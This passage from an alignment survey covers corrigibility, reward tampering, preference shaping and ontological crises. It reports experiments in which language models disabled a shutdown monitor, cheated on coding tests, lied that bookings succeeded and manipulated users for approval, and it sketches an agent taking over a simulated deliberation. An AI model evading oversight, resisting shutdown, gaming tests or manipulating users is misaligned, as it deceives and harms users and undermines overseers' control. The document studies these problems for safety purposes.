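The balance can also be fragile. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered a machine that receives its compensation on reaching a place where people can switch it off with a button. The machine goes there and accepts shutdown if avoiding the place would leave it slightly worse off, but it stays away if avoiding the place would bring a small gain, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else. Designers could adjust the compensation to keep the machine exactly indifferent at all times, but then nothing would determine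 which action it took.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses part of this problem by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty but rewarding it for accepting them. Suppose an agent on its way to a target has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. Under its original goal, going straight there is worth 10 if it refuses the request and 5 if it accepts, while a detour to disable such requests is worth 9. Hudson's agent instead receives, for each action, the value that action would have had if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Going straight there and accepting is then worth slightly more than 10, so it becomes the best choice.

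Hudson proved that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't reward the agent for keeping that goal, with no loss of performance before an update arrives. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it ignores later rewards, so tampering with the reward comes too late to help. This matters because *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that an agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot meet all the usual criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it can replace its later rewards with a large enough constant. The paper instead proposes using several reward functions and giving those for safety strict priority over the one for the task.

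In grid worlds, Hudson's agent usually behaved as intended, while agents given standard training almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. Models that could disable the monitor did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when the instructions described the transformed goal. The models still cheated on about 92 per cent of the tasks, because the method makes an agent accept a better goal but doesn't supply one. Some of the fragility Carey described also remains. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates in ways that lose it nothing, so designers have to make sure that interference always carries some penalty.

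### Treating the goal as a hidden fact

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise an intended reward function that it assumes is fixed, and it treats what people say and do as evidence about that function. It can't tamper with the function, because by assumption no action affects it. This assumption excludes cases where the agent changes what people want. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions much like those for current-model scoring, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes to the user as early as possible.

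The weak point is the link between evidence and goal, which the designers have to specify because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the link from experience. Designers often assume that people act nearly optimally to get what they want, which is false of anyone still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the goals of a person who improves with practice, proving guarantees for some methods and showing that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

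A mistake in the link can make the agent ignore correction. In one of Carey's examples, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, and only its user knows which. In one agent out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The user's orders might tell it which figure applies, but it ignores them because both figures are higher than the 1 it would get for the safe action or the 0 for shutting down. The user therefore loses 50 in one case out of twenty, which is enough to make the agent's average value negative. Carey found that hard-wiring the agent to obey a shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9, unless the agent can find a way around the place where the order applies.

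*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a disagreement over whether it is desirable for an agent to treat its own shutdown as evidence about what people want. Ignoring a mistaken shutdown order may be helpful, but the agent needs reliable information about what people want to recognise the mistake. The errors that most urgently need correcting also impair the agent's ability to judge whether the order is mistaken.

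Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager for evidence might forcefully interrogate users to find out more about their preferences. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't prevent this, because the agent would be speeding up its learning without changing what it expects to learn.

### Asking what people would have said

Designers can avoid writing the link by hand if they define the goal through a situation that the agent didn't affect. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour. This agent can write the reward function itself. If it instead has to maximise what somebody *would have* written had it never been switched on, it can still put a message in the envelope, but that message isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

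The general method is to choose a harmless default policy and have the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following that policy, whether or not it actually follows it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert. Its job at the door is to give wristbands to people old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. People check only 1 per cent of its decisions at the door, so to sell more drinks it gives everyone a wristband.

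Armstrong and O'Rourke changed the reward at the bar to depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the reward. Two-thirds of the people who look old enough are old enough, so serving one of them earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and serving someone who looks too young earns −1/3. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. It is still wrong about some of them because it avoids checking cards, which would lose it a point.

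Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a grid version of the career example. Money lies one step from the agent and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step the other way is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step away, the mother is two, and every step costs 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone values the two careers equally. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. By that standard, the fully trained agents earned:

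| What the parents would say | Ordinary value learner | Default-policy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5: visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.9: takes the money at once |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1: avoids both parents and takes the money | 0.9: takes the stethoscope at once |
| Either answer from each, independently | 2.45: asks the father, who is closer | 5.0: asks the mother |
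| The same answer from both, but unknown | 5.2: asks the father | 5.2: asks the father |

In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the row below, it stays away from both parents for the same reason the cake-or-death agent didn't ask. The scores show how much worse the learner does as a result, but they are calculated as if the mother is right, which the default-policy learner also assumes.

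This method requires predicting what would have happened under a default policy instead of describing how evidence relates to goals. Everitt and colleagues consider that an advantage, because an agent can learn from experience how people update its reward function, as long as they would update it the same way under the default policy. Making these predictions can take a lot of computation, and the agent may still press people for information that improves its predictions.

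The most serious drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose the bar staff take a wristband from an adult who has had too much to drink. The robot would keep serving that customer, because the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every card. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable when people want actual control over the agent. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

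Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process and plans for what it may find out, but ignores the possibility that people will replace the process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the designers can substitute a process that always returns the reward function they have installed, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

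## When does an agent gain by changing the people it models?

The methods described so far mostly keep the agent's beliefs about what people want accurate. Accurate beliefs don't stop an agent from changing people if its goal is to satisfy them as they will be, because changing them is then a real way to succeed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries brings more satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her and orders fast food when she asks, and she ends up truly satisfied.

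The assistant hasn't deluded itself, because it knows what Alice wants now and correctly predicts what she will want later. A better model would only help it find the most effective reassurance. Like Plan C in the archive example, this is preference shaping, which means changing what people want so that they are easier to satisfy.

### The easy problem and the hard one

Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, the designers have an evaluator they can place inside the agent, such as a program that counts delivered parcels. An agent that tries to raise the evaluator's future output may tamper with it, but it has no incentive to do so if it scores plans with its current evaluator. In the hard problem, the standard is a human being, and any model of that person the designers install will be incomplete. The agent therefore has to keep learning from the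 real person, whom it can influence.

Dewey's value learner, which has a pool of candidate utility functions, doesn't obviously remove the incentive to manipulate people. Demski points out that nobody has shown how to set up the agent's uncertainty so that it gains nothing by manipulating them. *The Pointers Problem* adds that the difficulty could remain even if an agent could learn human values and translate them into its own concepts, because telling it to maximise those values while it is still uncertain about them may give it perverse incentives.

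*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick test of a design, which is to imagine that the agent has a magic button that rewrites people's brains. If pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility, the design has a problem, however harmless the task. In the post's example, the agent only has to flag handwritten nines in a collection of digits. People tell it which flags were right, and a neural network trained on their answers gives 1 for a correct flag and −1 for a mistake. The agent scores its plans with the network it expects to have later. If it expects to flag 100 images and get 95 right, its score without the button is 95 − 5 = 90. A button that made people approve every flag would raise the score to 100, so the agent would press it.

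The post suggests that the agent could plan with a model in which its actions have no effect on how people update its values. This model would be false, but it would still remove the incentive, because the agent would expect the same answers from people whether or not it pressed the button. The agent would still have a reason to learn, for instance by playing practice rounds that improve the network without counting towards its score.

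An agent that passes this test gains nothing by changing people's judgements, but it might still change people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### Judges from one time, outcomes from another

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it to reinforce their own behaviour. He later accepted that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness.

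His later design, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, has two stages. One system observes people without acting and builds a model of the world that includes them. A second system acts, and scores each possible future by asking the simulated people to rate it from 0 to 1. Write u_d(x)(y) for the rating that person d, as they are in history x, gives to history y. The simplest version uses

u_d(future)(future)

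The agent can raise this number by improving d's life or by altering d. Hibbard therefore changes the first history:

u_d(present)(future)

Here, people as they are today rate the future. The agent runs two copies of its model, one at the present and one at the future. It lets each simulated person from the present explore the future world through sights and sounds, then asks for a numerical rating. It weights the possible ratings by their probability and averages over everyone. Most people today would presumably give a low rating to a future in which a machine had rewritten their brains, so the agent has a reason not to press the magic button.

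The list of people is also fixed at the present, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please. In the general form of the function, the judges can come from any time, and a judge who has died counts as a rating of 0. If the average excluded dead judges, the agent could raise it by killing dissatisfied ones.

The design has more trouble with people who change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Nora asks the agent for a lawn. Within a year she will have lived through a drought and will want plants that need little water, whatever the agent does. Her ratings, invented for illustration, are:

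| | Lawn | Dry garden |
|---|---|---|
| Nora now | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Nora in a year | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The agent plants the lawn, and a year later Nora has a garden she rates at 0.2. Her simulated visit to the future might prevent this, because she could see the brown grass and lower her rating. But a short visit wouldn't help much if her reasons for the low rating took a year of gardening to appreciate.

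Hibbard proposes replacing the judges regularly. He asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the agent must periodically redefine its utility function. The redefinition is part of the agent's design, so it happens even if it scores badly by the old function. Like the agents that ignore time inconsistency, this one plans as though its present standard will last. It therefore won't resist the redefinition, but it may undo next year what it does this year.

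Each redefinition is based on people as they are at the time. If the agent's work has gradually made Nora indifferent to her garden, in steps too small for her to mind, she will judge as someone who no longer cares about it.

### When actions change the person as well as the world

Carroll and colleagues developed a formal way to compare choices like these. The usual model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability

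T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

covers both kinds of change. It is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the designers have to decide which one scores each step.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his usual views. Bob rates the two actions like this:

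| | Bob with his usual views | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the views Bob holds at that step. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 and showing him the theories every time is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Over only two steps, doing nothing is worth 20 and converting him is worth 0, so the system leaves him alone. If the system instead scores all three steps by Bob's original views, converting him is worth −300.

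In a second example, which has the same numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. In a third, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but would dislike the life. In a fourth, clickbait briefly pleases a reader but then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

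Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. For a person who starts in the original cognitive state, these lead to the following behaviour:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob and Diana | Derek | Reader, over a short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Influence | Encourage poetry until the last step | News |
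| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The one they would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how they change | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | The person's at this step, ignoring all later ones | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
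| Privileged | One that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Derek's case shows that an agent can change people even when it gives no weight to their later preferences. If the agent serves Derek's initial ambition, it makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates every step at −10. The agent isn't trying to change his preferences, but achieving what he first wanted changes them.

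Making the agent short-sighted doesn't reliably help. A short-sighted agent ignores the long-term harm of clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets an agent benefit from influence that works slowly or lowers reward at first. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a one-way change between two reward functions. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, the change is optimal under real-time reward over any sufficiently long horizon.

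ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. Among those policies, it picks one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. For Bob and Diana, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

The objective can permit influence in other cases, sometimes with bad results for the person. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The agent can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because the influence scores higher than inaction under each of Charlie's possible reward functions. But Charlie is now worried and still short of his target, and he rates his situation at −5, down from −1.

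Because Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical, no objective that depends only on those numbers can both protect Bob and get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may not be identifiable from the mathematical structure alone. One objection is that the model leaves out how the change happens. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, from changes of view in response to good reasons, which can benefit people. Designers could separate some cases by recording whether the agent told the truth and whether the person knew what it was trying to do, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can include everything relevant. Even Diana's case is disputable, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

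### Which preferences should count?

The case for serving a person's present preferences is that they belong to the person who asked for help, and the agent can't improve its score by replacing them. The main objection is that this locks those preferences in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the agent starts work, an agent serving his initial views will keep him one, and will even convert him back if he recovers.

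Later preferences draw on more experience, often reflect refined judgement, and belong to the person who has to live with the result. But the agent can influence who that person becomes. A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's ratings must be wrong, and that his −100 should be more negative if he minds conversion so much. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep escalating without end. Adding up the ratings also assumes that Bob's different selves use a common scale, which philosophers dispute.

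A compromise is to use the preferences people would have had without the agent's influence, as methods based on a harmless default policy do. This works well for Nora, who would have come to want a dry garden anyway, so the agent can plant one now. It works less well for a tutor whose pupil would never have come to enjoy mathematics without the tutor, because the tutor gets no credit for improving on what would have happened. It also requires a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a recommender system that has to show people something.

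Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise the deeper objection that people form many of their preferences through interaction. Even asking a question can affect the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences change, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and have good evidence for them. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. Their approach allows helpful changes, but somebody still has to decide which ones those are.

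Designers could also appeal to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can observe such preferences, so the agent has to estimate them. Demski describes how an agent might influence even an imaginary standard. Suppose an agent tries to do whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The imagined society might simulate the real world, including a copy of the agent, to understand the decision it faces. If the copy could break out of the simulation, it could take over the deliberation and make the society's values easy to satisfy. Demski suggests that the agent should ignore any influence it has over its estimate of its own utility function.

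Carroll and colleagues don't think any of these answers is correct in general. They see a trade-off between a cautious agent that often does nothing and one whose designers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without settling the question.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

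In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what language models learn when training rewards them for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. They used the same model to simulate users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback in every setting but one, where they used GPT-4o-mini. Training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers then repeated the process with the updated model.

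Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had succeeded. In another test, only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and treated the other 98 per cent properly.

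One safeguard, adding standard safety data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Another safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no change.

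Not all of this is preference shaping. The therapy users already wanted what the model encouraged, and the booking users received false information. The advice setting comes closest, because its users were undecided. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action, which made users more likely to take it. Those who took it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two steps, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to influence the people who rate them, but not that training leads them to slowly change what those people want.

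A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, this weighting should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward influence that takes longer to increase their satisfaction.

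*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same problem in a commercial chatbot. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training target and kept them only to help rank candidate responses.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines whether the effect depends on the model having information about the user. When users' traits were visible, training on their satisfaction produced targeting like that in the 2024 experiment. When the traits were hidden, the model couldn't single out the users who wanted validation, and it became more likely to endorse users' conduct in general. Hiding users' traits may therefore prevent targeting without removing the incentive to please. The general shift should at least be easier to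 detect, because a test with ordinary users would reveal it.

Ordinary use of language models can also change real people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from language models every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the models came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised, though personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. These models had not learned to cause such changes. Testing for preference shaping would require training a model on real users' ratings over a long period and measuring what the users wanted before and after. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studied language models competing for simulated audiences, also leaves real human feedback to future work.

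*Long-term Measurements* (2026) objects that current training methods count only people's immediate preferences and ignore how those preferences may deteriorate. It recommends measuring long-term effects, such as the loss of users' own skills, and turning the measurements into rewards. It also suggests steering systems towards behaviour that produces good outcomes in their "mental model of users". If the reward came from that model, a system could raise its reward by helping users, changing them, or making its model of them less accurate.

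## What can still go wrong when the current model does the scoring?

Suppose an agent scores every future with its current model of what people want now, and all the assumptions behind that method hold. It then has no reason to edit the model, and it gets no credit for making people easier to please. But the model may still be wrong about what people want, or about the world they live in.

### Plans that look better than they are

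In the archive example, the agent's current model gave sensible scores. Suppose instead that the model scores an index by whether every letter has a plausible entry. The agent could invent names and dates for the letters it can't read. The designers would object if they knew, but the model gives this plan 0.95, against 0.7 for an honest index with gaps. The agent can get the higher score just by finding this plan, without altering the model or the designers.

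A wider search makes the agent more likely to choose a plan that scores well only because of a flaw in the model. Suppose one plan in a million achieves nothing but scores 1 because of such a flaw, while the best plans that work score 0.95. An agent that considers 1,000 plans at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a worthless plan that scores 1. If it considers 3 million, the chance is about 95 per cent. If it finds one, it will prefer it to every plan that works. This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated.

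Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the mistake is making an agent pursue good evaluations at all. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, so he benefits from any flaw in her judgement. If she finds the gym teacher attractive and overrates plans that involve the gym, he has a reason to spend his time there. Current-model scoring doesn't prevent this. The second child can score every plan with his current model of his mother, without tampering with her or the model, and still pick the plan that she would wrongly rate highest.

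Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide how it searches as well as what it picks. An agent that wants diamonds can ask how many diamonds it would get by searching in a certain way. In the example above, it might know that very wide searches usually end in a worthless plan, even though it couldn't recognise that plan as worthless. Considering 3 million plans is then worth 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Considering 1,000 is worth nearly 0.95, as long as honest plans are common enough to turn up. The agent therefore chooses the smaller search. It isn't looking for an overrated plan, though it may still pick one by accident.

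One objection is that somebody has to give the agent this value, and the same errors can get in at that stage. If trainers reward an agent for showing them pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may come to value the pictures. Another objection is that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its errors. An evaluator that can inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its finished plan is harder to fool.

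The contrast between the two children is also less clear in borderline cases. An agent that wants diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves impurities in them, and it then has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for savings pushes it towards stones that its concept wrongly counts as diamonds. Turner can answer that this agent, unlike one that wants high evaluations, wants to get the question right. That gives it a reason to be careful, but being careful won't help with an error it can't detect.

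A Bayesian correction, in which the agent distrusts very high scores, has a similar limit. If the agent knows that nine in ten plans scoring 1 are worthless, it should value such a plan at about 0.1 and choose the honest plan instead. But as Turner notes, the correction relies on the agent's estimates of its own errors, and a wide search will also find plans for which those estimates are wrong.

Designers can instead limit the search directly. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent of a set of plans that its designers trust on the whole. Suppose the model overrates plans in the set by at most 0.001 on average. Even if all the overrating falls within the top 1 per cent, the model overrates the chosen plan by at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 on average. But the designers have to find a set they can trust, and a quantilizer has no special reason to build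 successors that are quantilizers.

Whether exploiting a flawed model amounts to self-delusion depends on the goal. The child who wants good evaluations would exploit the flaw more if he learned about it. An agent that wants diamonds is making an ordinary mistake, which it would correct if it could. In both cases, extra capability helps if it makes the evaluator more accurate and hurts if it only widens the search.

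### Goals that no longer refer to anything

An agent can reduce its errors by learning a better model of the world, but its goal may not carry over to the new model. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use that definition to score a state.

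De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then use the old utility function:

new utility of s = sum over o of φ(o | s) · U(o)

Here s is a state in the new model, o is a state in the old one, and φ(o | s) is the probability that s corresponds to o. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models behave as similarly as possible. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, applying an action there and translating the result back should give the same result as applying the action in the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

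He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the second row below. The last row, which isn't in de Blanc's paper, applies the same translation to a different goal.

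| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching place in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the old third place | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the result is as expected. For the other goal, the agent goes to the fourth place, which is right only if the designers meant "next to the right-hand end" rather than "third from the left". These were the same place in the old corridor, so the old utility function doesn't show which one they meant.

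De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models with the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. He also considers defining utility over observations, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent may manipulate whatever produces its observations, as it does with the delusion box. A goal about the world avoids that problem but does not automatically carry over when the model changes.

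Designers can't avoid this problem by defining their terms more precisely. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that has to make diamonds, which are made of carbon. The designers could define carbon atoms by their six protons, and protons by their quarks, but quarks might turn out to be made of something else. Even if the designers knew exactly what a diamond was, they might not be able to find diamonds in the agent's model.

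People seem to manage because most of what they value, such as friends and houses, is described at a level that new physics doesn't change. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when a concept is sure to survive in this way. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate chunks of a gas. Each model has hidden variables that account for everything the chunks have in common, so once those variables are known, observing one chunk reveals nothing more about the other.

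Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when each chunk alone determines her variable. Temperature very nearly meets this condition, because measuring either chunk reveals it. The chunks therefore share the information about temperature, and any variable that accounts for everything they share must contain it. So the goal in de Blanc's example could survive the loss of atoms if the designers stated it in terms of temperature.

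The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two batches usually agree, so seeing one leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for an unseen fair toss. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

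This is the most promising reply to de Blanc's problem, but a goal may not meet its conditions. The old and new models must make the same predictions about the chosen parts of the world, whereas an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts something better. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree elsewhere, so the designers would need to base the goal on things the old model already predicted well. Some things that matter to people, such as a wish that someone has never mentioned or acted on, also don't qualify because they don't leave traces in two separate places. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so the agent still has to find it.

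An ontological crisis isn't self-delusion if a fixed rule translates the agent's goal into its new model. But if the agent could choose the translation by how well it would score afterwards, an agent at the left-hand end of the corridor could decide that its goal had always referred to the left-hand end. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, its designers translate the utility function into every model it might adopt. This removes the choice but requires the designers to anticipate the models. A more capable agent will probably go through more of these crises because it learns more, and its eventual concepts may be further from any that its designers could check.

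### Goals the agent can't calculate

An agent may have an exact definition of its utility function and still not know what values the function gives. Someone who has promised to pay a friend a sum equal to some distant digit of pi knows the rule, but she doesn't know what she owes until somebody calculates the digit. An agent in this position has to estimate its own utility function. It can't resolve its uncertainty by looking at the world, because the uncertainty is about the result of a calculation.

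Most errors are ordinary mistakes that shrink with more computing power. Demski's ideal society is a harder case, because the agent's own choices affect the result of the calculation. The agent serves the conclusions of an imaginary society, but a simulated copy of the agent might take over that society and change its conclusions. The copy runs the same program on the same information, so if the real agent adopts a policy of taking over any simulation it finds itself in, the copy does too.

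An example with invented numbers shows why the agent might try. Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 by the society's uncorrupted conclusions, and the copy has a 5 per cent chance of taking over, after which anything the agent does is worth 1. Adopting the takeover policy while also working honestly is then worth 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.715, so the agent prefers it if running the policy reduces this value by less than 0.015.

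Current-model scoring doesn't prevent this takeover, because the agent neither replaces its utility function nor falsifies its beliefs. The function's definition is the same before and afterward, and the agent correctly believes that the society reached the corrupted conclusion. This is closer to preference shaping than to self-delusion, except that the people whose preferences change are imaginary. The agent understands exactly what it is doing, so the takeover isn't a mistake.

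If the agent follows Demski's suggestion and ignores its influence over the conclusions, both policies are worth 0.7 before subtracting any utility lost in attempting the takeover, so the agent has no reason to attempt it. The suggestion resembles the indifference methods, but it applies to the result of a calculation instead of an event in the world.

This suggestion has problems. If the agent already thinks something else has probably corrupted the society, ignoring its own influence doesn't help, and it will serve the corrupted conclusion. Designers would also want the agent to disregard its copies' behaviour only when estimating its own goal, because taking account of copies is often sensible elsewhere. For example, two identical agents can each gain by cooperating when each knows that the other will choose as it does. There is no accepted theory of how to separate the two cases. Designers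 could instead stipulate that the society never simulates agents, but the society would then have to give advice without checking what an agent would do with it.

More capability makes this case worse, because a cleverer copy has a better chance of escaping. It doesn't fully fix the ordinary case either. The rule that an agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in a favourable direction holds for an agent that already sees everything its beliefs imply. An agent that is still working through the arguments might be able to delude itself using only sound ones, by examining just those likely to favour an easy goal and so raising its estimate.

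### Deceptions the model can't represent

An agent facing the original delusion box knows that the box replaces its observations, so if its goal is about the world, it can see that using the box achieves nothing. But no agent has a perfect model, and some situations will deceive it in ways its model can't represent. Demski calls these situations generalized delusion boxes.

The household program from the beginning could run into such a problem. Suppose it tracks toilet paper by weighing the shelf, and it can also open the kitchen window. Its model includes rolls, deliveries and weight, but not damp. On a wet night with the window open, ten rolls soak up enough water to weigh as much as twenty. The only explanation available in the model is that ten more rolls have arrived, perhaps delivered by a courier through the window. Opening the window is free and buying ten rolls costs money, so the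 program opens the window on wet nights.

The program's goal is about rolls, and it scores the plan with its current model, which predicts a full shelf. An observer would mistake this for wireheading. One way to tell the difference is to add damp to the model. A program whose goal is rolls will then close the window, while one whose goal is a high reading will keep it open. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a bot that values observations and wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality. An agent with a goal about the world would enter such a virtual reality only by mistake.

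The agent doesn't want to make such mistakes, but they aren't random. An unknown flaw in the model does little harm if it makes a plan look worse than it is, because the agent avoids the plan. If the flaw makes the plan look better than it is, the agent carries it out, and may do so again every time it rains. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the error is in the agent's model of the world rather than its model of what people want.

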